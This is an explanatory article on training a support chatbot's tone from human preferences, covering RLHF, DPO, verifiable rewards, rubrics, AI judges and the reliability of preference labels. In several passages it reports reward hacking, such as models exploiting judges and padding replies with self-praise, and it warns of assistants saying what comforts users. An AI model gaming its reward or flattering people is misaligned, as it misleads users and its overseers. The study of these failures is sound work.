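# Training a Chatbot's Tone from Human Preferences When No Program Can Check the Result

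## The support chatbot and the ways of training it

Preference training adjusts a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, using people's choices between its replies. A person reads two replies to the same message and marks the better one. Developers gather thousands of these choices and train the model to write more replies like the ones people picked. The technique suits qualities such as tone, which most readers recognise at once but would struggle to define. Tone is how a reply comes across to its reader (warm, curt, formal, condescending), as distinct from what it states or promises.

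Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, describes this part of training as largely a matter of style and of preferences that are hard to quantify. He gives the example of a person panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells the person to practise, sleep and stop overthinking it, while a warmer one acknowledges that the situation sounds stressful and then gives much the same advice. Neither reply is wrong, so a reader can pick the nicer one. The choice is harder when the nicer reply is false, as often happens in a shop's customer support.

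Take an invented shop that gives refunds within 30 days of purchase and offers only an exchange afterwards. On day 35 a customer writes to the shop's chatbot that her new jacket is too tight and that she would like her money back. The chatbot might send her any of these:

| Reply | Tone | Under the policy | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | curt | right | "The 30-day refund period is over. You can exchange it." |
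| B | warm | right | "I'm sorry the jacket didn't fit. The 30-day refund period is over, so I can't return your money, but I'd be glad to exchange it. Which size would suit you?" |
| C | warm | wrong | "I'm sorry the jacket didn't fit. Since you've only just missed the 30 days, I'll happily refund you in full. The money should reach you this week." |
| D | curt | wrong | "Refund approved. Allow five days." |

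The shop wants B. Reply A probably loses it some goodwill. Reply C does more harm, because the shop must either pay money it doesn't owe under its policy or have someone take back what the chatbot promised. Reply D does the same harm and is less charming. A reader who chooses between A and B is judging mostly tone, since both replies refuse the refund and offer the exchange. B is also three times as long as A, which may influence some readers. A reader who chooses between A and C has to weigh tone against truth, but the record shows only which reply she chose.

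### Adapting a model after its first training

During pretraining, the first phase of training, a language model learns from a huge body of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The resulting model can continue a text, but it doesn't reliably answer the user. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model at this stage, which received the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave the right name, then continued with unrelated text, including a convention on plant varieties and a note about the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training the same base model further, answered in two sentences and stopped. Developers call this further training post-training. A shop can adjust its chatbot's tone either through post-training or by rewriting the chatbot's standing instructions.

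Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example replies. It needs demonstrations, which are customer messages paired with replies that competent support agents wrote. Training raises the probability of each token in those replies.

SFT gives a model the basic habit of answering and can teach it a good deal of style, but the data it needs is a weakness when the goal is tone. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that good demonstrations are expensive and that politeness or tone seldom has a single correct response. Dozens of other replies would serve the customer as well as B does, yet training on B favours B's particular words. Liu and colleagues add that people often find it much easier to compare two replies than to write an ideal one.

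That difference in effort is the practical reason to use preference labels. A preference label records one person's choice between two replies to the same message. The chosen and rejected replies form a preference pair. Unlike a demonstration, the pair also includes an example of what to avoid.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these labels in two steps. Developers first train a reward model, a separate model that scores replies, so that the replies people chose tend to score above the ones they rejected. The chatbot then writes new replies, and the reward model scores them. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. RLHF therefore needs preference labels for the first step and unlabeled customer messages for the second.

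The best-known early method is the one used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and rank model outputs, four to nine at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. They used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. That result is somewhat circular, because the model was evaluated with the same sort of judgement used to train it. But labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred the new models at about the same rate, and on tasks where the answer had to stay within a given text, the InstructGPT models made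 things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. So training on preferences need not make a model less accurate, at least when labellers are told to consider truthfulness, as these were.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, using the reference model as a baseline. People supply only the preference pairs, and the chatbot writes no new replies during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* from the same objective that RLHF optimizes, so developers often treat the two as alternatives.

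Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human preferences with a verifier, a program that scores an output by checking, without anyone's judgement, whether it meets the goal of the task. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) defines this reward as deterministic and typically either 1 or 0. The method needs a stock of tasks and a verifier that works on all of them. Mathematics and programming often supply both, because a program can compare a final answer with the known one or run the code. In the shop's case, a program with access to the purchase date can establish that 35 is more than 30, but it is much less clear what program would establish that B is kinder than A.

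Some developers now try a middle option between a verifier and human labels. They use a rubric, which is a written list of criteria for scoring a reply, and an AI judge, which is a language model that scores or compares replies. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a setup in which each criterion has a weight, positive for something desirable and negative for something to avoid, and the judge answers yes or no on each. The reward is the share of the total weight that a reply earns by meeting the good criteria and avoiding the bad ones. Suppose the shop gives 3 points for offering the exchange, 1 for acknowledging the customer's disappointment, and −3 for promising a refund. If the judge reads every reply correctly, B earns 7 of 7 points, A earns 6, C earns 1 and D earns none. Real rubrics are longer. Those in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), for questions in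 medicine and science, had 7 to 20 items per prompt, and a language model wrote them from reference answers.

In practice these methods are mostly stages of one process. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a more recent family of open models, describes supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, in that order. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the family's 7-billion-parameter Instruct model used about 2.2 million examples for supervised fine-tuning and about 260,000 preference pairs for DPO. The first two stages are optional, since some models in the family went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

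*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the name RLVR, reports scores for its 405-billion-parameter model after each training stage. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's chat replies with a baseline's, the model won 30.4% of comparisons after SFT, 49.8% after DPO and 51.4% after RLVR. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, it scored 63.4 after SFT, 59.9 after DPO and 67.3 after RLVR. Nearly all the gain in win rate came from DPO, the preference stage, while the gain in mathematics came from RLVR, which uses a verifier. These results cover only one model, and a win rate reflects everything a judge may like, so the 19-point rise after DPO is not a reliable measure of tone. The results do fit the division of labour in Lambert's textbook. By his account, even DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model known for large-scale RLVR, finished training with a round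 that combined verifiable rewards with reward models for general preferences.

### From choices to scores

A choice between two replies is a yes-or-no fact, while training needs a number. Reward models and DPO usually get from one to the other through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that its two namesakes published in 1952 and that also underlies sports and chess ratings. It supposes that each reply has a score, r, and that only the gap between two scores affects the choice:

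P(B preferred to A) = σ(r_B − r_A), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, known as the sigmoid or logistic function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the gap is 0 and the probability that a person picks B is σ(0), or one half. As B's lead grows, that probability approaches 1 but never reaches it.

Suppose the shop shows A and B to 100 people and 75 prefer B. The odds in favor of B are 75 to 25, or 3 to 1. The gap in scores is the natural logarithm of the odds, so r_B − r_A = ln 3, about 1.10. Putting that back into the formula gives 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75, which matches the share of people who preferred B.

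The scores have no zero point. If we add 10 to both r_A and r_B, the gap between them stays the same, and so do the predictions. Liu and colleagues make this point when they note that comparisons can identify only differences in reward. A high score therefore shows only that a reply beat the replies it was compared with, which may all have been bad. If the shop only ever compared C with D, C would presumably win most of the time and get the higher score, even though both replies promise a refund that the policy rules out.

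Gaps also add up, so the model can predict comparisons that nobody has made. If 60 of another 100 people prefer C to B, perhaps because C brings better news, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the gap is ln 1.5, about 0.41. C then leads A by 1.10 + 0.41, or about 1.50 when added before rounding, and the formula predicts that about 82 people in 100 would choose C over A. C gets the top score even though it gives away the shop's money, because the formula has a single number for each reply and no separate place for whether the reply is true. In its standard form, the formula also treats all labellers as sharing one set of scores, so the 25 who preferred A count as noise around the majority's taste, even if they are customers who like a short answer.

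### What the shop has to find out

Before it pays for labels, the shop needs to know why tone has no verifier. Liu and colleagues state that verifiable rewards do not directly encode tone or style, which seems right in general. But a program can easily find a banned phrase or a missing greeting, so the shop would waste money paying people to check for these. It has to work out how much of tone remains after those checks.

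Another question is where preference methods are still the main tool. InstructGPT's developers had people rank outputs partly because there were few other ways to judge open-ended replies. A company today could write a rubric in an afternoon and have an AI judge apply it to every reply, so it needs a reason to keep asking people instead.

The shop also has to decide how far to trust the labels. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization*, a guide for developers, recommends DPO for chat messages "with the right tone and style". It tells developers to supply a "correct" and an "incorrect" response for each prompt, but later calls them preferred and non-preferred. The first pair of terms doesn't fit a comparison of A and B, since both replies are correct and one is just more pleasant. The terms do fit B and C exactly, but a labeller who reads quickly and likes good news may well mark the incorrect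 reply as correct.

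## Which parts of tone a program can check

Many programs score a reply without determining whether it is good, so the shop needs to know what makes a program a verifier before deciding how much of tone to leave to programs.

### What a verifier has to do

A verifier has to meet three conditions:

1. It runs without anyone's judgement.
2. It returns the same verdict on the same output every time.
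3. An output that passes meets the goal of the task, and this stays true even after training has pushed a model to pass.

A sum is close to ideal for a program to check. Suppose a customer named Ruth exchanges a tight $80 jacket for a larger one that costs $95, and the chatbot has to tell her what she owes. A program can subtract one price from the other and look for 15 in the reply. This requires no human judgment and gives the same result every time. Passing also means that Ruth has the right amount, provided the price list is correct and the program reads the reply properly. How the program reads the reply starts to matter once training begins. If it accepts any reply containing 15, a model can pass by listing several amounts, and training will reinforce that habit. The shop can prevent this by requiring a single amount in a fixed place.

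Unit tests, which run code on a chosen input and compare the result with the known right one, also come close, but how much they catch depends on how many cases they cover. For example, a function that decides whether a refund is due might have one test for day 10 (yes) and one for day 35 (no). A version that wrongly applies a 20-day limit would pass both, but a test for day 30 (yes) would catch it.

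Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured how often wrong solutions to programming problems pass the problems' public tests. Two small language models wrote the solutions. Before any training against the tests, between 20% and 67% of the solutions that passed were wrong, depending on the model and the set of problems. The solutions that failed were all wrong, because the tests check only things that every correct solution must do. Xu and colleagues call this one-sided verifiability, meaning that the tests can prove a solution wrong but can't prove it right.

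Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) write in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* that the verifier in mathematics and code is exact, but this is true only if the tests are thorough. Their point about other fields matters more for the shop. In those fields, nobody measures how closely the checker's reward matches the true goal, so a developer who sees the reward rise can't tell improvement from reward hacking. Even a reward computed by a program can rise without any improvement. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book on training against such rewards, mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

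Some researchers use "verifiable" less strictly. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, apply it to any signal that a computer can check automatically. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, reserve it for tasks where correctness can be measured objectively against a definitive ground truth. A search for the word "hello" meets the first definition, but it meets the second only if the task was to say hello.

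### Sorting the shop's tone guide

Most companies that care about tone write a guide for their support staff. Here is a plausible one for the shop, with what a program can check in each line.

| Line in the guide | What a program can do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Never write "unfortunately", "as per our policy" or "you failed to" | Search for the phrases | Nothing |
| Stay under 60 words | Count them | Nothing |
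| Open with a greeting | Compare the first words with a list | Whether the greeting suits the message |
| Use the customer's name once | Look up the name and count | Whether it sounds friendly or stern |
| Write so that a 12-year-old can follow | Apply a readability formula | Whether a 12-year-old really could |
| Apologise before stating the policy | Check that "sorry" comes before "30 days" | Whether it is an apology |
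| Be warm but not gushing | Count exclamation marks and words like "delighted" | Where warmth turns into gushing |
| Take the complaint seriously | Check that the reply mentions the jacket | Whether Ruth would feel that anyone had listened |

The top half of the table is cheap and reliable to check. Reading level is a little less direct. The Flesch-Kincaid formula, a common choice, estimates the American school grade that a text requires:

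grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

A 12-year-old is in grade 6 or 7, so the shop might set the limit at grade 6. The formula always gives the same text the same score, but it doesn't measure meaning, so a string of short nonsense words would pass.

For the last three lines, the program checks for something that often accompanies what the shop wants, but can also appear without it. For example, a real apology usually contains the word "sorry", but so does "I'm sorry you feel that way", which isn't a real apology.

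The following reply to Ruth passes every check in the table:

> "Hello Ruth, thank you for writing. I'm sorry to hear you no longer fit the jacket. Our refund period is 30 days, which most people manage to count. I'd be happy to exchange it for you. We stock some very large sizes."

The reply to Ruth has 42 words in five sentences and reads at about a grade 3.7 level. It contains a greeting, a thank-you, an apology and an offer of help, and everything it says about the policy is correct. But it also insults her by saying that she has put on weight and can't count.

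Reply B, the one the shop wants, fails two of the checks because it has no greeting and doesn't use Ruth's name. If the shop adds "Hello Ruth" to the front, both replies pass and the program can't rank one above the other. But B was already kind without the greeting. Failing the greeting check shows only that a reply broke a house rule, whereas failing a unit test shows that the code is wrong. So even failures, the reliable side of one-sided verification, are a somewhat unreliable guide to tone.

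The table shows the difference between measurable and verifiable. Reading level is measurable because a formula turns the text into a number that carries some information. It would make tone verifiable only if that number were enough to determine whether the reply came across as the shop intended. The shop might well find, over thousands of chats, that short replies with a greeting get fewer complaints. That would be a good reason to track length and greetings, but the shop would still know very little about how the reply to Ruth came across.

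### Why the rest of tone has no verifier

One might blame the guide. Perhaps "takes the complaint seriously" is just lazy drafting, and a more careful author could replace it with things a program can count. The argument against this has three premises:

1. Tone depends on the reader and the situation as well as on the words.
2. Competent readers of the same reply differ.
3. A reply can satisfy any fixed list of surface features without having the intended effect.

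If all this is right, no such list is enough to verify tone. But some of the premises are weaker than others, so it matters how much the conclusion depends on each.

Many different replies to Ruth would be equally good, which is the most obvious difference from arithmetic. The list leaves it out because a program can still check answers when many are right, as long as something distinguishes them from the wrong ones. In code, for example, many distinct programs satisfy the same specification, and a test suite can accept them all, as Majumdar (2026) points out in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, a theoretical paper.

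Whether a reply's tone is appropriate depends on the situation. "Which size would suit you?" is a friendly question to Ruth, but it would be awful if she had written that she bought the jacket for her father and he has since died. A program that reads only the reply can't tell these cases apart. But the shop could give it the whole conversation, just as it gives the refund check the purchase date.

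Majumdar's theory makes room for this. He defines a ceiling, R*, as the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input can resolve, and splits the shortfall in two:

1 − R* = δ_r + δ_u

Here δ_r is the part that further information would remove, and δ_u is the part that would remain because the right output has no fixed value. He counts a user's style preferences as information that somebody could supply. If the shop knew that Ruth likes short answers, it would be more certain whether to send her A or B. So the first premise means that a tone verifier would need a lot of context, but doesn't rule one out.

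Disagreement between readers is a more serious obstacle. A program that always ranks B above A contradicts the 25 people in 100 who preferred A, and they may be reading just as carefully as the rest. Majumdar calls a task unverifiable whenever δ_u is above zero, and his examples include creative writing and open-ended advice. This definition doesn't establish whether support replies are unverifiable, and his evidence is suggestive at best. On most writing benchmarks, the leading models have similar scores well below full marks, whereas on the mathematics benchmarks where their scores are similar, the top scores are nearly perfect. We would expect this pattern if good writing has no fixed standard, but also if current models share the same faults.

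Nearly everyone would agree that the reply about counting to 30 is rude, so differences of taste can't be the reason a program lets it through. Even where customers disagree, the shop could set a definite standard, such as counting a reply as polite enough if 8 customers in 10 say it is. But the only way to find out whether a reply met that standard would be to ask customers.

I expect a sceptical engineer to attack the claim about lists first. If a rule bans "manage to count", a model could still write "It must be hard to keep track of dates", and if that is banned too, it could write something else. This doesn't require any intention to be rude. Polite and rude replies that both pass earn the same reward, so training doesn't steer the model away from the rude ones. Tu and colleagues report a milder form of the problem, in which models tend to overfit to a small set of checkable constraints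 and then struggle on IFBench, a benchmark of 58 constraints from outside that set. Training with verifiable rewards did improve precise instruction-following there, so it should suit rules like the word limit.

Nobody has proved that every possible list fails. A list with millions of weighted features is, in effect, a learned classifier, and a good one might flag most rude replies. But its weights come from people's judgements of which replies are rude, and the shop would have to ask people again to find its mistakes. The safest conclusion is that no known program verifies tone, and that the closest ones use a standard that comes from readers.

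### AI judges, trained comparisons and customer outcomes

An AI judge is a program that can run without a person present, but it differs from a verifier such as a unit test, mainly because its verdicts rest on judgement, which a verifier is supposed to make unnecessary. Its verdicts are also less consistent. Tu and colleagues note that changing the order of the options, the random seed or even how the computation is split across chips can shift results by as much as the gains that papers report.

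A model judge can miss most errors even where right answers exist. Xu and colleagues had their two small models look for errors in solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. When a model reported an error, the solution was wrong at least 95% of the time. But the models flagged only 9% to 13% of the wrong solutions, and about 45% of the solutions they passed were wrong. A stronger judge would presumably catch more, but using a stronger model doesn't seem to be enough for judging writing. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models, when asked which of two sections of an academic paper was better, usually picked a model's version over the expert original. Models can also learn to exploit a judge's habits, which makes the judge's approval even weaker evidence of quality.

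A cleverer proposal is to make comparisons verifiable. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried this for creative writing in *Writing-Zero*. They trained an AI judge on about 10,000 of the clearer writing pairs from an in-house collection of preference data. The judge reads two texts, writes a critique and scores each text from 0 to 10. The core of its reward is +1 if it scored the chosen text higher and −1 if it scored the rejected text higher.

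That rule is a verifier, since it requires no new judgement and always gives the same result. But it verifies only that the judge reproduced the label. If a hurried labeller picked C, which makes a false promise, over the honest B, the rule rewards the judge for picking C.

The judge then trains the writing model. For each prompt, the model writes a group of texts, and one picked at random serves as the reference. A text that the judge scores above the reference gets +1, and any other gets −1. No rule checks the judge at this stage, and its accuracy was modest. It agreed with the stored labels on 57.5% of pairs in a test of cultural and creative writing, and on 54.8% in a test of everyday writing such as text messages, which is closer to a support chat. Chance is 50%. The same judge reached 87.4% on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, so either writing preferences are unusually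 hard to predict, or the labels are noisy, or most likely both.

Even so, the method did some good. Human evaluators compared a model trained this way with its starting point on 166 prompts. They preferred the trained model 47 times and the starting point 13 times, with 106 ties. Against a version trained with an ordinary reward model, it won 28 times and lost 18, with 120 ties. That result is much less convincing, since a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven nearly one time in five. The method's best result may be that it resisted one kind of reward hacking. When Jia and colleagues trained the base model with an ordinary reward model, it learned to add passages explaining how well its text met the request. With the pairwise judge, those passages were about a seventh as long. The method produced a better learned reward for writing, but the word "verifiable" applies only to how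 the judge was graded.

The shop could also measure customers' behavior instead of their opinions. It could record whether Ruth accepts the exchange or buys from the shop again, which matters more to the business than any score. But customers respond to money as well as tone, and C would probably get a better rating than B until the promised refund failed to arrive.

### Adding code to a learned reward

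Li and colleagues accept that no program can verify open-ended writing, and they use code for a smaller task. In one experiment, they train a 27-billion-parameter model to continue stories. An AI judge scores each continuation against a rubric derived from expert human writing. Training on that score alone had the side effect of lengthening the model's average sentence from 13 words to 27, while the human authors averaged 17. The model also wrote fewer paragraphs.

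A short program can exactly measure features such as sentence length, paragraph count and punctuation. Li and colleagues therefore compared these features with those of the human continuation of the same story, and multiplied the judge's score by the result. With multiplication, a continuation can't fully make up for bad writing by matching the human's punctuation.

| | Human authors | Before training | AI judge only | AI judge and code |
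|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Question and exclamation marks per 100 words | 1.11 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Overall surface match | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

The code repaired most of the damage to sentence length and paragraphing without lowering the rubric score. It hardly changed the use of question and exclamation marks, and the overall match ended only slightly higher than before training. This was a small study of fiction, but a shop whose chatbot has drifted into long sentences could try the same repair if it had a good human reply to compare with each message. The code probably wouldn't detect an insult, since the rude reply to Ruth has the same sentence lengths and punctuation as a polite one.

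Xu and colleagues suggest a different way to use checks that can only find faults. The usual training algorithm rewards answers that pass and penalizes answers that fail, while theirs penalizes failures but does not directly reward passes. It also weakens the penalty when few of the model's attempts at a problem pass, and applies none when all of them fail, because failures alone don't show the model what to write instead. The smaller of their two models initially solved 46.9% of a set of programming, logic and mathematics problems in at least one of 16 attempts. The usual algorithm raised this to 48.9% and the new one to 52.9%.

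Those tasks have right answers, so the shop can't infer anything about tone from the size of the gain, but the principle is easier to apply. The shop can reject a reply that contains "you failed to" without giving any credit for "Hello Ruth". It can also run the checks before it collects any labels, and repair or discard the drafts that fail, so that it doesn't pay anyone to reject a reply for lacking a greeting. Labellers would then see pairs such as the repaired B and the reply about counting to 30, which the program scores equally.

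## What a quick preference label measures

After the checks have run, the shop has pairs of replies that only a reader can judge. A labeller reads two replies to Ruth and clicks on one after perhaps half a minute. How useful that click is depends on what the shop wants to learn from it.

A quick preference label is good evidence of tone because the labeller reads the reply much as Ruth will. She'll read it once, probably on her phone, and feel looked after or brushed off. The shop wants to influence that kind of quick reaction, and the labeller's is a sample of it. More time could even make the sample worse, since someone who ponders a reply for ten minutes is no longer reading it as a customer would.

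Whether a reply is correct doesn't depend on anyone's reaction. Reply C promises a refund on day 35, which is wrong however pleasant it is to read. To know this, the labeller has to look up the purchase date, count the days and read the policy. If she skips those steps, even a sincere choice is no evidence about whether the promise is true.

The labeller is only an approximate match for the customer. She hasn't paid for a jacket that doesn't fit. She also sees two replies side by side, which Ruth never will, and may find A short only because B is next to it.

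A label on one reply also can't show how customers will react to the same tone over many replies. "I'm sorry the jacket didn't fit" is pleasant once. If Ruth has to write four times about her exchange and gets a similar apology each time, she may start to suspect that nobody is reading her messages. A chatbot that always sounds delighted to help may also mislead customers into expecting a yes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the more serious example of a health assistant that learns to say what patients find comforting in the moment instead of what helps them over time. They warn of this risk but didn't measure it. A shop whose customers write once or twice a year can probably accept this problem, but a service that people use daily should also have labellers judge whole conversations.

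### How long people take to choose

Much of the evidence about such judgements comes from PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, asked what they valued in a chatbot, and had them talk to 21 language models. Participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100 without showing it to them. They had no guidelines on what made a reply good. The task took each participant 70 minutes on average and produced 68,371 rated replies in total, or about 90 seconds per reply. Participants must have spent much less time than that judging each reply, because the 70 minutes also covered the survey, writing their own messages and answering questions about their choices.

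Some labels take much longer. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds, or about seven minutes, just to choose between two replies. The questions were deliberately hard and the replies long. When annotators also marked the passages they liked and disliked, the time rose to only 455 seconds.

People doing the same task can also work at very different speeds. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had annotators compare pairs of stories, each about 500 words long, on six dimensions, and reports that their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. To finish a pair in the median time, the fastest annotator would have had to read about 550 words a minute, roughly twice as fast as most adults, even with no time spent on the ratings.

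Replies A and B total 40 words, so a labeller can read both and form an impression in ten seconds. Looking up Ruth's order would take longer. Extra time helps the labeller judge correctness only if they spend it checking.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) let annotators consult search engines and language models. It found that many pairs gave very ambiguous signals, including some where both replies asked for clarification and differed only in phrasing. It prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those that an annotator couldn't decide. That makes sense for a general reward model, but a team that copied the procedure could lose many of the pairs that carry information about tone.

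### Whether people would choose the same reply again

A label is of little use if the same person would have chosen the other reply a week later. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labels record no real preference. They take the idea from survey research, where Philip Converse found in 1964 that people asked the same political questions at different times often gave barely related answers.

To look for this in AI training data, they searched PRISM and PluriHarms for near-duplicate items that the same person had rated. In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a request is from 0 to 100. They called a pair inconsistent if its ratings were at least 15 points apart, and found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

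Both figures probably overstate the problem. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had identical replies, so in the rest the person may have had a reason to give different scores. In PluriHarms, all 673 comparisons come from seven pairs of requests, and in four of those pairs one request was more harmful than the other. In the three pairs with equivalent meanings, which are a fairer test, the two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of comparisons and by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

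The most striking evidence is a set of 44 cases from PRISM in which someone had rated the same model's identical reply to an identical message, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them into four types:

| Type | What lies behind the rating | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but has to answer | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
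| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | The person misread the reply or misunderstood the task | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the user's message: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, though not yet a settled one | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 |

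The 57% figure for non-attitudes can't be applied to labels in general, because the researchers selected cases where the scores disagreed, which excluded nearly everyone with a firm preference. They also assigned the types using their own judgment. Context may explain some of the swings, since PRISM participants saw several replies together, and a plain greeting could look better beside a broken reply than beside a lively one.

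The types are still useful because the shop should handle each one differently. It should discard non-attitudes or give them less weight, ask a clearer question where people construct their answers, and fix the form where people misread it. Genuine preferences should stay in the data even when they conflict.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies, because they persist among raters who passed attention checks and rated clear-cut items consistently. They also argue that averaging over many raters won't remove the noise, because it is skewed in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This is a good argument, although part of the pattern may be mechanical,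 since someone who rates nearly everything at 95 has little room to be inconsistent. They leave open whether filtering or reweighting the labels would produce a better reward model.

Sliders may also make people look less consistent than a simple choice would, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their sliders added noise. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives a closer comparison for the shop. Ten people compared the same pairs of replies again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers, and preferred the same reply in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. They were less consistent when they had first called one reply only "slightly better".

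To see what 68% means, ignore ties and suppose that a labeller picks her usual favourite with probability p each time. The chance that she makes the same choice twice is

p² + (1 − p)²

which equals 0.68 when p is 0.8. So the result is what we would expect from people who go against their own usual preference one time in five.

If 75 people in 100 preferred B to A, it may be that 75 always prefer B and 25 always prefer A, or that all 100 pick B three times out of four. The Bradley-Terry gap is ln 3 in both cases, but the shop has a distinct group of customers who want short replies only in the first. If the shop asked everyone again, people with fixed tastes would always repeat their choice, while people who waver would repeat theirs only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

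Repetition won't catch a labeller who consistently answers a different question from the one the shop intended. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. If a labeller takes "better" to mean "saves the customer money", she'll choose C over B every time, and the shop may count her among its most reliable labellers.

### Confident wording and missed errors

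How a reply sounds can also affect whether people notice its mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in an early experiment in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, with hidden instructions to sound cautious, assertive, simple or complex. Crowdworkers then looked for errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of the replies themselves. The table gives the percentage of replies in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

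| Instructed style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers reported errors a little over half as often as the researchers did in cautious replies, but less than a tenth as often in assertive ones. Complex language had no comparable effect, although Hosking and colleagues had expected it to make a reply seem more credible. The exact ratios are uncertain, because the researchers' figures appear to rest on about 60 replies per style and the researchers knew what they were testing. But crowdworkers reported far fewer errors than the researchers in every style, and the gap was largest in assertive replies.

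The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. They earned 60 pence for each pair of replies and a median of more than £13 an hour, so the typical worker spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time they had to check both replies for seven kinds of error, so they can't have looked up much.

Another part of the study suggests why they missed so many. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed people a reply that the same model had written for a different request. People rightly marked these replies as irrelevant, but also as less factual, even though a statement's truth doesn't depend on the request. The researchers suspect that people's first impression of a reply influences their more specific judgements. If so, a pleasant first impression could make an error easier to miss.

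Asking people to look for errors might correct this. Workers who looked for errors gave overall scores that followed the errors more closely than the scores of a separate group who gave only an overall rating. However, the first group had also marked the errors, so a bad impression could have affected both their marks and their scores.

Assertiveness also differs from warmth, since the most assertive reply to Ruth may well be D, the curt "Refund approved." So the experiment is better evidence about confident promises than about kind ones.

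### Stated values and rewarded features

Length can also make a reply seem more accurate. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 PRISM ratings from 1,396 people and compared replies to the same message. A reply one standard deviation longer than average scored 5.56 points higher, the largest effect among the 12 textual features measured. Lists and headings raised the score by 1.93 points, while refusals and disclaimers lowered it by 2.14. Length swayed people even though Kirk and colleagues had told the models to stay within 50 words, partly to prevent this.

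Participants also perceived longer replies as more "factual and informative". The survey treated these as a single quality, even though a longer reply has room for both more information and more mistakes. The result gives the shop reason to suspect that B received some of its 75 votes because of its length.

Before rating anything, PRISM participants said how important various qualities were to them. Chen and colleagues tested whether people who cared more about a quality also rewarded it more. They first measured each quality by signs in the text, such as the density of numbers and capitalised words for factuality. Stronger stated priorities raised the reward for these signs by an average of only 0.09 points, indistinguishable from zero. They then measured each quality by how strongly other participants perceived it in the model that wrote the reply. With this measure, the average increase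 was 0.93 points, a clear effect.

So people seem to reward what they say they value, as far as they can perceive it. But neither measure establishes whether a reply is true, and other people's perceptions may contain the same mistakes. A labeller can honestly say that correctness matters to her and then choose C because it seems correct.

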